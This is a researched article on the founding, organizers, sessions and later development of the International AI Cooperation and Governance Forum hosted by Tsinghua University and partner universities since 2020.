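# The International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum: its founding at Tsinghua University and its organizers

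## Who set up the forum, and why at Tsinghua in 2020?

The International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum is a yearly conference where academics, officials, company executives and staff of international organizations discuss how countries should govern artificial intelligence together. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) hosted the first one in Beijing on 18 and 19 December 2020, with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) as supporting organization. Tsinghua now hosts it jointly with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the National University of Singapore, and the three held the latest forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, according to *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

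### The setting in 2019 and 2020

"AI governance" is a loose term for the laws, technical standards, voluntary codes and institutions through which governments, companies and researchers try to steer how people build and use AI. Chinese officials tended to speak of it together with development. In February 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology set up an expert committee on the subject, and the principles that the committee issued that June, in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), begin from the wish to "better coordinate the relationship between development and governance". There are eight of them. Fu, in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, lists fairness, respect for privacy, "safety and controllability" and "agile governance" among the eight. (Fu is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who became I-AIIG's honorary dean.)

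About three weeks before the committee published, a group that included Tsinghua, Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, had issued the Beijing AI Principles and called for cross-border cooperation, as Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) reported. Governments, companies and NGOs elsewhere were also issuing AI principles. Such principles are not binding. The first international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe drew up, opened for signature only in September 2024.

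Relations between China and the United States, the two countries with the most advanced AI, were meanwhile getting worse. On 21 November 2019 Fu shared a stage in Beijing with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言* (Fu, 2019) presents China's policy as one of broad international dialogue and common rules. In her later essay Fu recalls asking that day whether the two countries could work together or would "use technology to weaken or harm one another". By her account, Kissinger answered that the basic question was whether they were entering a truly adversarial relationship. Fu is a party to this quarrel and blames Washington, so her essay is better evidence of how Chinese foreign policy people saw the strain than of what caused it. She also writes that academic ties had held up, which helps to explain why a university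 might step in. She cites a finding in Stanford's AI Index for 2022 that Chinese and American researchers wrote more AI papers together between 2010 and 2021 than those of any other two countries.

I-AIIG's *About the Forum* gives the COVID-19 pandemic as the first reason for holding the meeting. Hospitals and governments had used AI to detect and diagnose the virus, trace contacts, recognize faces and monitor recovery, which raised worries about privacy, inequality and new kinds of discrimination. The second reason is the large number of AI principles and the debate over how to balance AI development against the control of its risks. I-AIIG does not mention US-China rivalry there, though in a speech that June its dean had urged the two countries to work together on AI.

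### The institute

Tsinghua approved I-AIIG in April 2020, eight months before the forum. It is a "university-level" institute, meaning it belongs to the whole university rather than to one school or department. According to I-AIIG's *Overview*, its purpose is to research policy needs and the theory of global AI governance, in order to raise Tsinghua's academic influence and policy leadership in the world and provide "intellectual support" for China's part in the field.

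That last aim means that the body that invites foreigners to Beijing to discuss how the world should govern AI also exists partly to help China do well in those discussions. I-AIIG states the aim openly on its page about the forum. The announcement by Tsinghua University (2020) leaves it out and refers to "a platform for global dialogue" and a conversation about an international governance framework. Both descriptions can be true, but a reader who sees only the announcement will think the host is more neutral than it claims to be.

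The account of the founding comes entirely from Tsinghua, but outsiders who later described the institute largely agree with it. Concordia AI (2023), a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, calls it "an AI governance think tank". *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a paper about which Chinese bodies could work with other countries' government-run AI safety institutes, recommends I-AIIG only for international cooperation, not for technical research, testing or standards. It recommends BAAI in all three of its categories. So the institute does policy research and brings people together, and has no significant laboratory of its own.

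### Who held which post

I-AIIG's *Agenda* (2020) for the December forum gives most of the institute's leadership as it then stood. Xue Lan was dean, Fu Ying honorary dean, Yang Bin board director and Liang Zheng vice dean. Andrew Chi-Chih Yao chairs the academic committee. (English titles wander from page to page: Xue is also "president", "executive president" and "director" of the same institute.)

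Xue studies science and technology policy as well as crisis management. He earned his doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, and from 2000 to 2018 he served as associate dean, executive associate dean and then dean of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, according to Caixin's *Xue Lan*. By 2020 he was dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua's college for international master's students.

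Yao brought standing in computer science. He had won the Turing Award, the field's highest prize, and was dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences when the forum opened (Tsinghua University, 2020). Yang came from the university's administration, where he was a vice president from 2014 to 2025. Integral Conversation's *Professor Yang Bin* also lists the posts of provost and dean of the public policy school. His research is on leadership and organizations. 谢 still lists him as head of I-AIIG's management committee in December 2026.

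Liang did much of the chairing in June and December 2020. His other jobs are the best clue to where the institute came from. As of March 2024, he was a professor at Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, director of the university's Center for AI Governance and deputy director of its China Institute for Science and Technology Policy, according to the school's *CGTN专访丨梁正:中国在人工智能监管领域的探索与实践* (2024).

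The second center, the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy, is much older than I-AIIG. Tsinghua founded it in 2003 with the support of the Ministry of Science and Technology, and Xue directs it. Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management credits the institute with work on the national medium- and long-term plan for science and technology, the revision of the law on scientific and technological progress, and a joint study of Chinese innovation policy with the OECD. The Center for AI Governance is also based at the school. The school's *Center for AI Governance* (2024) lists law, humanities, social sciences, education and two AI institutes among the center's backers.

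Neither center describes I-AIIG as its offshoot, and I-AIIG says only that it draws on Tsinghua's "existing resources". Still, the same man runs I-AIIG and the 2003 institute, and he has the same deputy at both. I-AIIG seems to be the science policy group's move into international AI questions, under a title that put it on the level of the whole university. The group lacked experience of diplomacy.

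### Fu Ying and the security center

Fu Ying brought diplomatic experience to the forum. She joined the foreign ministry in 1978, served with the UN peacekeeping mission in Cambodia in 1992, and became ambassador to the Philippines in 1998, to Australia in 2004 and to the United Kingdom in 2007. From 2009 to 2013 she was a vice minister, first for Europe and then for Asia. She then joined the National People's Congress, China's legislature, where she chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee and acted as spokesperson until 2018. That year she became the committee's vice-chair, a post she still held when the forum began. CISS's *FU Ying* gives this career history.

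CISS is the Center for International Security and Strategy, the Tsinghua think tank that she founded. A list of news items from Tsinghua University dates her appointment as adjunct professor to 31 October 2018, and CISS's *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026) dates the center's founding to 7 November, a week later. In a message on its founding, she writes that she proposed the center herself. She wanted three qualities in a Chinese think tank on foreign affairs. It should be "thirst-quenching", giving policymakers realistic and specific work that they can use. It should be good at "speaking-out", because she thought the world had too little information about China and much of what circulated was biased. It should also serve others. According to CISS, she said that think tanks are not "ivory towers" and must serve "the Party, the country and the people".

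The two missions she set for CISS follow from this. It was to study world order and security and advise on foreign policy, and to explain Chinese ideas and policies abroad through exchanges of every kind. She named artificial intelligence among its main research interests, alongside national security. The center now describes its role more bluntly, saying that it "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors". An international conference on AI is close to the core of that role, and CISS went on to run the security session of the first forum.

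The two institutes have shared people from the start. In 2020 Fu was chair of CISS and honorary dean of I-AIIG. The December 2020 agenda lists Xiao Qian only as deputy director of CISS, but according to CISS's page, she is now also a vice dean of I-AIIG and runs Tsinghua's office of international affairs. The same page lists eleven senior scholars, apparently the center's academic committee, with Xue Lan first.

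### The panel of June 2020

Tsinghua already had a venue for such meetings in the World Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international security that it has hosted since 2012 and that CISS organizes. AI had been gradually entering the program for two years. In July 2018 Lora Saalman, an American specialist on Chinese security policy, spoke on three AI panels there. EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Speaks at 2018 World Peace Forum* (2018) records her remark that the debates were not purely academic, because people like Fu were chairing them. On 9 July 2019, CISS held a full session on AI technology and governance, with Fu as moderator. She argued that the risks of AI cross borders and that countries should look for a way to govern it together. According to CISS (2019), speakers covered standards, hackers and the military uses of AI, and two Tsinghua students presented a survey in which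 young people worried more about jobs and personal data than about war.

The pandemic forced the 2020 edition online, in a reduced form. On 16 June, two months after Tsinghua had approved I-AIIG, the new institute and CISS jointly ran a panel on "AI in the Post-Pandemic Era". Liang Zheng presided. CISS's *World Peace Forum Special Video Conference Holds Sub-Forum* (2020) names five speakers:

- Xue Lan
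- Zhang Yaqin, dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research and, until 2019, president of the Chinese internet company Baidu
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and founder of its Center for Human-Compatible AI
- Wendell Wallach, an ethicist of technology at Yale University
- Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies

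Xue argued that the pandemic had shown that no country can isolate itself. He said AI had helped with early warning and data collection, but it is a tool whose role depends on how people choose to use it. He proposed that China and the United States work together on AI in a spirit of "cooperation, coordination and healthy competition", for the good of the technology and their relations. The summary that CISS published doesn't include a mechanism for doing so.

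Russell made three more concrete requests: that people always know whether they are talking to a machine or a human, that machines never be allowed to decide to kill people, and that countries avoid a "strong AI arms race", by which he presumably meant a race to build AI with the general abilities of a human being. Any country could adopt the first rule alone, but the other two require rivals to trust or check on each other, which was the harder problem in the summer of 2020.

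Zhang drew on Baidu's practice during the outbreak and wanted companies to make agreements with their users, so that people know what happens to their data, consent to it, and can hold someone accountable for a breach. Wallach warned that digital technology had deepened inequality, and that accidents would follow as people handed more tasks to complex systems. Tegmark talked about AI and peace, starting from a picture of US-China relations as an eagle and a pigeon. CISS, the organizer, adds that he applauded China's commitment to a "community of shared future for mankind", a Chinese diplomatic slogan. This is CISS's paraphrase, and some of the wording may be its own.

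The first forum, in December 2020, had much in common with the June event. It kept the pandemic frame, with the theme of AI cooperation and governance "in the Post-COVID World". Both Tsinghua bodies took part again, as did four of the six June participants: Xue, Liang, Zhang and Tegmark. Russell and Wallach are not on the December program, although I-AIIG's *Academic Committee* now lists Russell as a member alongside Zhang. The 2019 session influenced the forum at least as much. Six of its participants returned in December 2020: Fu, the computer scientist Zhang Bo, the AI ethics researcher Zeng Yi, Yu Yang of Tsinghua, the internet law scholar Wu Shenkuo, and Tom Stefanick of the Brookings Institution, the Washington think tank with which CISS had begun a joint project on AI weapons in October 2019.

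The June event was a single panel at a security conference, without the United Nations or the Chinese ministries, and part of the discussion was about two countries. The December meeting ran for two days under its own name, and its invitation named a UN agency. I-AIIG's *About Previous Forums* (2024) gives the number of guests as 70.

It is unknown who first had the idea of a separate forum. Neither Tsinghua's announcement nor the accounts by I-AIIG and UNDP name a person. UNDP (2020) writes that it "joined Tsinghua University to support" the event, which suggests that the Chinese side initiated it. Xue is the obvious candidate, as head of the host institute. Fu is also plausible, since she had been calling for international talks on AI governance for more than a year and had a conference staff at CISS. This is a guess based on their positions, and the idea may equally have come from Yang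 Bin or someone not named in any program. UNDP and Tsinghua both call the forum the first of its kind in China. That may well be true if they mean a stand-alone international conference on governing AI, but many of the same people had been meeting at Tsinghua to discuss the subject since 2018.

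## What happened at the first forum, and who ran which part?

The World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, the Chinese government's main international AI event, could also be considered the first such forum. Several national ministries founded it in 2018, according to Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*. SHEITC's *The Cloud Summit of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2020 opened* (2020), a notice from Shanghai's economy and information commission, dates the start of the 2020 edition to 9 July, five months before the Tsinghua forum. 陈 (2020), a reporter for the magazine Xinmin Weekly, describes scientists, entrepreneurs, officials, lawyers, ethicists and experts from international organizations making proposals there on AI legislation, ethics and standards. The Tsinghua forum's guest list was similar.

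WAIC is mainly about technology and industry, though. According to TechNode's *WAIC 2020 International Day recap* (2020), it focused that year on the development of AI, "especially its industrial transformation". The five people who launched its International Day were a Shanghai official, the head of a UN investment office and three businessmen. The Tsinghua forum was entirely about governance, so it can still claim to be the first of its kind.

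### Aims and attendance

Tsinghua had advertised a global dialogue. I-AIIG adds that guests were to share their understanding of AI cooperation, exchange "the wisdom of international governance" and propose topics for future academic research. In its report on the opening, Tsinghua says cooperation should make AI work for people instead of "creating new divides". UNDP wanted AI to serve as a "global public good" and hoped people from different cultures would come to understand each other's approach to governing it. Nobody promised a declaration or an agreement between governments. Of these aims, only proposing research topics would produce a written result that an outsider could check.

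The meeting took place online and in a lecture hall in Tsinghua's main building. I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2020* reports more than 200 online participants in addition to the 70 guests. TUSDG, Tsinghua's institute for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, writes that the guests came from more than 60 institutions and that the online audience was also invited. Both counts come from within Tsinghua. The guest count fits the agenda, which names 67 different speakers and moderators, so the "guests" were probably almost all people on the program. Neither institute says how many of them were in the room. Most of the foreigners presumably spoke by video because of the travel restrictions in December 2020.

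The timetable suggests the same. The first day ran from 9 a.m. to 10:30 p.m., and the late session, which included four Americans, began at 8 a.m. Washington time. The second day ended at noon.

### The opening and the plenary

Yang Bin hosted the opening. Qiu Yong, then president of Tsinghua, and Beate Trankmann, the head of UNDP's China office, welcomed the guests. Wang Qinmin, a former vice-chairman of China's national political advisory body, gave the opening speech. Five keynotes followed, three of them by officials from the ministries of science and technology, foreign affairs, and industry and information technology. The other two were by Fabrizio Hochschild, the UN secretary-general's adviser on digital cooperation, and Zhao Houlin, who led the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

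Trankmann (2020) warned in *Opening Remarks by Ms. Beate Trankmann* that algorithms can carry the biases of their programmers, and that their need for data invites abuses of privacy. She said the digital divide would widen without investment in networks and education. She asked what an international framework for AI cooperation would look like and left the answer to the guests. The text of her remarks also includes a greeting to a vice-minister, Li Meng, who is not on the agenda or in Tsinghua's report on the opening, so the lineup may have changed late.

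Hochschild sent "warm greetings from New York", as UNDP's text of his speech, Hochschild (2020), in *Opening Remarks by Mr. Fabrizio Hochschild*, records. He was blunter than Trankmann. In the edited version that the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN published, Hochschild (2020), in *How to maximize the benefits of AI while curtailing potential risks?*, says that AI can serve mass surveillance, "whether for reasons of political suppression or for commercial exploitation". He saw three obstacles to a global framework:

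- 3.6 billion people, mostly in developing countries, had no internet connection, while rich countries were adopting AI fast.
- Many existing AI initiatives had no members from poorer countries.
- Data from those countries was often inaccurate or incomplete, so common standards for sharing data could shut them out.

His remedy was for the UN to bring governments, companies, academics and civil society together. Although one would expect a UN official to say this, the second obstacle supports his case because nearly every country already belongs to the UN.

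The plenary, on AI governance after COVID, began with the technical speakers Andrew Yao, Zhang Bo, Yolanda Gil (a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence), and Chaesub Lee (who ran the ITU's standards bureau). Liang Zheng then moderated talks by Fu Ying, Zhang Yaqin, Xue Lan, Wang Lei (the foreign ministry's cyber coordinator), and Kay Firth-Butterfield (the head of AI at the World Economic Forum).

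According to TUSDG's summary, Xue argued that technology can solve many governance problems by itself, but that AI develops faster than societies can agree on norms, because making norms is a slow process. He therefore called for "agile governance", a phrase from the Chinese principles of 2019. He wanted countries to start from existing international mechanisms and look for common rules along the way. Xue co-directs TUSDG, which may be why its summary includes no objections. An obvious objection is that rules that change quickly are harder for several countries to negotiate and for companies to plan around.

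### Who organized what

Bodies other than the host and the supporting organization ran parts of the forum. The agenda lists two of the five thematic sessions under another body's name, and UNDP writes that it organized two more.

| Part of the forum | Who ran it | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Forum as a whole | I-AIIG as host, UNDP as supporting organization | Both describe their roles this way |
| Opening and plenary | I-AIIG | Its board director, dean and vice dean presided |
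| AI against COVID-19 | Probably I-AIIG | Its dean gave the welcome and its vice dean moderated a panel |
| AI and the Sustainable Development Goals | UNDP | UNDP's own account; a UNDP moderator |
| AI and international security | CISS | Label in the agenda; CISS's own account |
| International cooperation on AI governance | UNDP | UNDP's own account; a UNDP moderator |
| Security and safety of data and AI | BAAI | Label in the agenda; a BAAI moderator |

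I-AIIG lists only itself under "Organizer" for the 2020 forum and only UNDP under "Supporting International Organization". CISS claims credit for only one session. People often call CISS a co-organizer of the forum, which overstates its role that year, but the mistake is understandable because I-AIIG and CISS were closely tied.

Later programs don't list CISS as a co-organizer either. For 2021, I-AIIG lists it among 15 "other partners". CISS again held the security session that year, with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss organization that mediates in conflicts. CISS (2021) reports that 11 experts from seven countries took part. For 2022, I-AIIG lists CISS among 19 "supporting partners", which by then also included UNDP. BAAI is on neither list, but the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where the moderator of BAAI's session also works, is on both.

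### COVID, development and cooperation

The session on COVID-19 was the longest, at three and a half hours, and included the most companies. Meituan, DiDi, Microsoft and Intel sent speakers, as did SenseTime and Megvii, two Chinese firms known for facial recognition. Effy Vayena spoke as co-chair of the World Health Organization's expert group on the ethics of AI in health, and a data official from a district of Hangzhou also took part. One panel compared the technology that countries had used against the virus, and another discussed how to govern AI after the pandemic. UNDP, CISS and TUSDG each wrote up the sessions they ran or attended, but none covered this one. That is a pity, because the session brought together companies that sold such technology and people who study its risks, which was I-AIIG's main reason for holding the forum.

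More is known about UNDP's session on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets in areas such as poverty, health and the environment. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said his team had looked at more than 8 million papers on AI and computer science and found that only 0.1 percent, or about 8,000, really concerned the goals. He called the studies "initial", and the share must depend heavily on the criteria for deciding whether a paper on, say, image recognition concerns health. Max Tegmark said that countries would "all win together, or all lose together". Thomas Davin of UNICEF argued that because about half the world was offline, the data used to train AI systems came largely from rich countries, and the systems reflected those countries' problems and assumptions.

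Zhu Xufeng, who runs TUSDG, objected to matching AI with one goal at a time. He said the goals depend on each other, so governments should look at how AI affects all of them together. For example, an AI system might raise farm output but use a lot of power (this example is not Zhu's).

UNDP's other session, on the second morning, was about international cooperation. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation responded to the worry that governance would stifle a young technology. He said that if nobody writes rules for AI, laws from an earlier era will govern it, and those can also hold back useful applications. Yeong Zee Kin, from Singapore's regulator for information and media, wanted countries to accept that principles would vary between regions and cultures, and to adjust their existing rules.

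According to UNDP, the panelists agreed that some form of AI governance is necessary and inevitable, and that it must include the private sector and leave room for innovation. This is a weak result, because Khan counts old laws as governance, which makes the first claim nearly true by definition, and the panelists did not settle who should write new laws. The speakers came from places such as South Korea, Malaysia, Singapore, Hong Kong and South Africa, and the agenda lists nobody from a mainland Chinese institution, so the consensus is little evidence of what Chinese officials or companies would accept.

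BAAI's session closed the forum. Zeng, the head of BAAI's center for AI ethics and safety, moderated it. The keynote speakers were Danit Gal of Cambridge, the philosopher Vincent Müller of Eindhoven, and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who spoke about the future of AI. The panel included Cao Jianfeng of Tencent's research institute, Deng Yafeng of the security company Qihoo 360, and the internet law scholar Wu Shenkuo. I-AIIG gives only the names and the topic, but the choice of speakers suggests an attempt to discuss data security, which Chinese companies and lawyers already worked on, alongside the longer-term safety questions that Müller and Yampolskiy write about.

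### The CISS session and the Brookings project

CISS used its session to present the first results of "AI and International Security", its joint research project with the Brookings Institution. The two teams had met in Beijing on 23 October 2019, in Munich on 14 February 2020 and online on 31 October 2020, according to CISS (2022). These meetings were track two dialogues, meaning unofficial talks between experts and former officials who have no authority to negotiate. CISS (2020) names the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, as backers. The project leaders, Fu and Allen (2020), name both as organizers of the talks, along with CISS and Brookings, in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. Berggruen's magazine, Noema, published the article the day before the session.

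John Allen, president of Brookings and a retired general who had commanded NATO's force in Afghanistan, spoke first. He said that AI competition between the United States and China was increasingly visible and that talk of an "AI arms race" was common. To keep such a race from running out of control, he wanted governments and private experts to take up the security problems the project had studied and agree on practical steps while the rules for these technologies were not yet settled. In Zheng's South China Morning Post report, *China-US relations*, Allen also says that countries need not return to Cold War brinkmanship.

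Li Bin, a Tsinghua professor of international relations who led the Chinese team, is not listed on the agenda but gave the most detailed talk. He started from two existing bodies of law, one on when a state may use force and the other, the law of armed conflict, on how it may fight. Li argued that engineers should build the basic norms of both into AI weapons from the design stage. He also wanted both the developers and the soldiers who operate the weapons to be trained in proportionality, the rule that the force must not be excessive for its purpose. Training developers makes sense because, while a soldier can hold fire when an attack looks excessive, an AI weapon that chooses its own targets will do what its designers and training data have prepared it to do.

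The panel then discussed "off-limits areas" for such weapons. Some panelists said that proportionality and distinction (the duty to tell civilians from combatants) apply during data collection and algorithm training as well as on the battlefield. The Chinese experts proposed borrowing a "traffic light" rule from data collection. It would forbid AI weapons from attacking civilian targets and allow them to attack only military targets that they had fully identified. Red probably stands for civilian and green for confirmed military, though CISS doesn't explain the colors. Zheng says that data could also be off limits and that the dialogues had covered human oversight of AI-enabled military systems.

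The rule is hard to apply because it depends on identifying targets correctly. At a seminar for the Chinese side of the project nine months later, which CISS (2021) describes, participants pointed out that an AI system might fail to recognize a civilian building with military targets inside, and that attacking it might break the rules of engagement. They also found that experts disagreed about what "fully autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" mean, which makes it hard to say which weapons a limit covers. Neither the traffic light nor Li's design rule gives one country a way to check the other's software. Allen and Li both assumed a good deal of trust, and the session ended with the participants agreeing that countries should build it through academic dialogue and exchanges of policies and documents.

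The project had held 14 rounds of talks by June 2026 and was still running, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

### Fu Ying's committee

Fu Ying made the forum's most concrete institutional proposal. At the plenary she called for an inclusive international committee on AI governance, and in the CISS session that evening she explained the idea using the example of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. Pugwash is a series of private meetings, begun in 1957, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Participants could explore ideas their governments were not ready to propose, and some of their work contributed to later arms control treaties.

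Fu argued from history that countries had agreed on how to govern nuclear weapons too late, after the weapons had put all of humanity in danger, and had neglected cybersecurity in its early years. She assumed that AI would become a weapon, so she thought experts should understand the risks and agree on rules before the technology matured. Her "Select Committee on AI International Governance" would bring together researchers, officials and policy specialists. In the transcript that Zheng quotes, she calls the committee "very necessary and urgent".

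The comparison with Pugwash is a little loose, because scientists attended Pugwash as private individuals, while Fu wanted government officials on the committee from the start. Their presence could give the committee's advice more weight, but officials tend to defend their government's position. UNDP, CISS and Zheng don't say in their accounts who would choose the members, or whether the committee would report to the UN or to anyone else. Fu's premise that weaponization is inevitable was also open to dispute. Hochschild had reminded the forum that the UN secretary-general wanted a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and Stuart Russell had asked in June that machines never decide to kill people. Someone who accepts Fu's premise has largely given up on a ban and will aim for limits on use, as the CISS session did.

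Much of the rest of her evening speech was official policy. She recalled Xi Jinping's message to the G20 summit that November, in which he supported more international meetings on AI to put the G20's AI principles into practice. She then turned to the "global initiative on data security" that Wang Yi, the foreign minister, had proposed in September. Wang wanted all countries to take part and to confirm its commitments in agreements with each other. His three principles were multilateralism, a balance between security and development, and "fairness and justice". CISS says the speech was about China's position. The committee is the only part that CISS does not trace to Xi or Wang, so it was probably her own idea or came out of the talks with Brookings.

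A year later, at the 2021 forum, Xue Lan applauded the idea of a similar international mechanism, but "within the UN system", according to UNDP's *Tsinghua AI Forum* (2021).

### The white paper

The forum produced one document of its own, which I-AIIG published in Chinese and English. The institute calls it a white paper in some places and an outcome report in others, and gives conflicting dates for it. I-AIIG's *Outcome Report* (2021) is dated 12 March 2021, but according to the institute's summary of past forums, the white paper came out during the 2021 G20 summit, which met in Rome at the end of October. Perhaps I-AIIG posted the text in March and presented it again during the summit, when a paper on AI governance might find more readers.

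## How have the hosts and the agenda changed since 2020?

Tsinghua hosted the forum alone for its first three years. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) became a co-host in 2023 and the National University of Singapore (NUS) in 2024. The University of Melbourne co-hosted only in 2025, when the forum met on its campus.

| Date | Place | Hosts | Supporting organizations | Theme |
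|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–19 Dec 2020 | Beijing | I-AIIG | UNDP | International AI Cooperation and Governance in the Post-COVID World |
| 4–5 Dec 2021 | Beijing | Tsinghua | UNDP | To Build a Balanced and Inclusive AI Governance System |
| 9–10 Dec 2022 | Probably Beijing | Tsinghua | UN agencies, including UNDP | AI Governance and International Cooperation for a Resilient Future |
| 8–9 Dec 2023 | HKUST, Hong Kong | Tsinghua, HKUST | UNDP China, UNESCO's East Asia office, the UN University's Macau institute, 13 Chinese and Hong Kong institutes and departments | Developing a Global Framework for AI Governance |
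| 2–3 Dec 2024 | NUS, Singapore | NUS, Tsinghua, HKUST | UNDP China, the UN University's Macau institute, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | International Cooperation on AI Governance |
| 26–28 Nov 2025 | University of Melbourne | Tsinghua, Melbourne, NUS, HKUST | None listed; UNDP China moderated a panel | Inclusive AI: Who Builds, Who Benefits? |
| 2 Dec 2026 | HKUST, Hong Kong | HKUST, Tsinghua, NUS | None named in press reports | Creating a Trustworthy, Safe and Inclusive AI Future Together: Global Cooperation and Governance in an Era of Human-Machine Symbiosis (translated) |

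The forum has not grown much, going by the organizers' own counts of experts and guests: 70 in 2020, more than 70 in 2021, more than 100 in 2022, over 50 in 2023, over 60 in 2024 and nearly 100 in 2025. I-AIIG also reports 3 million livestream views for 2021 and over 7 million for 2022, but one person can account for several views, and the institute counts only about 500 participants for 2021, online and in person. It gives no view count for 2023. HKUST, which hosted that year, said about 400 people joined on the first day.

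### The move to Hong Kong

Neither university gave a public reason for leaving the mainland. In its press release, HKUST explains why the world needs to talk about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and calls Tsinghua a long-standing partner. But Concordia AI, which chaired a session there, writes that the forum was using Hong Kong's position as a bridge between China and other countries. That may be Concordia AI's own interpretation, but it is plausible, and HKUST's council chairman and Hong Kong's justice secretary made much the same argument when the forum returned in 2026.

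The forum remained close to the Chinese government after it moved to Hong Kong. A deputy director of Beijing's liaison office there and a deputy commissioner of the foreign ministry were among the officiating guests. The move also gave the forum easier access to foreign diplomats based in the city. The consuls-general of Brazil and South Africa and the head of the European Union's office gave greetings, and Malaysia sent a senior official from its science ministry.

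Hong Kong's role as a bridge can also be awkward. Guo Yike, HKUST's provost, told the 2024 forum that when Hong Kong set out to build its first GPT-style model, an embargo made the processors hard to buy. His side then had to decide whose values the model should follow. Copying GPT's principles risked a conflict with national policy, while following Beijing's standards could undermine the "two systems" half of "one country, two systems". Koh, Norhashim and colleagues recount this in *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum*, the outcome report published by NUS. The report mentions technical work and talks with officials, but not which values the model adopted.

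### Does I-AIIG still set the program?

Tsinghua ran the forum in 2020, but by 2023 it shared the job with HKUST. HKUST's conference booklet lists an organizing committee of 14, with seven members from each university and the two presidents as chairs. Three of Tsinghua's seven came from I-AIIG: Liang Zheng, Xiao Qian and the institute's secretary-general, Lu Junqun. Guo was the committee's secretary-general. Xue Lan co-chaired the academic committee, where HKUST had eight seats and Tsinghua six. The booklet also lists I-AIIG among 16 supporting organizations, in alphabetical order, along with CISS and several HKUST departments.

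Control over individual sessions was even looser. Concordia AI chaired the session on frontier AI, UNDP co-organized the session on development, and Tsinghua's Institute of Education chose the speakers for a day on the digital humanities.

NUS went further in this direction. According to I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2024 Opens* (2024), five partners chaired panels: I-AIIG, Concordia AI, Hong Kong's generative AI research center, and two Singaporean bodies, AI Singapore and the AI Verify Foundation. NUS vice provost Simon Chesterman chaired the opening. In Melbourne a year later, Chesterman and Jeannie Paterson, director of the host university's center for AI and digital ethics, moderated three of the seven panels. A fourth panel consisted entirely of Melbourne computer scientists.

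Tsinghua has kept regular slots on the program. Yang Bin has spoken for the university every year since 2023. Xue gave a keynote in Singapore and moderated the plenary in Melbourne, releasing a report at each event. Liang moderated a panel at both. I-AIIG's *Agenda of the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2026) lists four speakers on the UNDP panel, three of them from Tsinghua, including Liang. I-AIIG therefore probably has a guaranteed share of the program, while the local host fills most of the rest. I-AIIG also keeps the forum's archive of agendas and outcome reports.

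### The UN's smaller part

UNDP led or helped lead four sessions in 2021, up from two in 2020. They covered the gap between countries in AI, climate, algorithmic bias, and the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that technology companies were then promoting. UNDP reports that panelists in the session on the gap between countries wanted more representation for developing countries. Since 2023 UNDP has had one session a year, on development, and Zhang Wei of its China office has moderated all three.

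The involvement of other UN bodies has varied. UNESCO's regional office supported the 2023 forum, but I-AIIG does not name it among the supporters for 2024. Officials from the UN's food, labor and women's agencies joined UNDP's 2023 panel, mostly by video. The United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching arm, has been the most consistent newcomer. Its Macau institute supported the forum in 2023 and 2024, and the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, was on the opening program each year from 2023 to 2025.

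### From the pandemic to frontier AI

The forum soon dropped the pandemic as a topic. By 2021 the main subjects were inequality between countries, climate and bias, and the official Chinese position focused on development. Wang Yongqing, a vice-chairman of China's national political advisory body, said that the country wanted global digital problems solved through "consultation, contribution and shared benefits" (Song and Luan, 2021, *Experts advocate international AI cooperation, governance*). The phrase outlasted those topics, and a version of it, "Extensive Consultation and Joint Contribution", is in the title of the report Xue released in Singapore in 2024.

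OpenAI released ChatGPT nine days before the 2022 forum opened, which left the organizers little time to respond. By the 2023 forum, it had changed the agenda. That year's booklet begins with generative AI and its "emergent capabilities", meaning abilities that developers had not trained for, and goes on to false output, fraud, disinformation and whether people can control such models. Microsoft, Meta, Huawei and the Chinese model developers Baichuan and Zhipu sent speakers. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and by then one of the best-known voices on AI risk, spoke by video link on whether democratic governance or "techno-libertarianism" should manage the risks of frontier AI.

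### The frontier AI session of December 2023

Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng chaired a three-hour session on the afternoon of 9 December about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Concordia AI is also the source for what people said there, so the account is not independent.

Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, opened the session. He said large models had begun to show signs of artificial general intelligence but also made things up and lacked robustness. He said China and others needed new theories of AI that people can interpret, as well as rules against misuse.

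The first half was about what scientists and developers could do:

- Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, presented its AI Safety Levels. Under this scheme the company must meet stricter security and safety standards as its models become capable of more dangerous things.
- Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of Elon Musk's company xAI, asked for better forecasting of what models will be able to do and more research into how they work inside.
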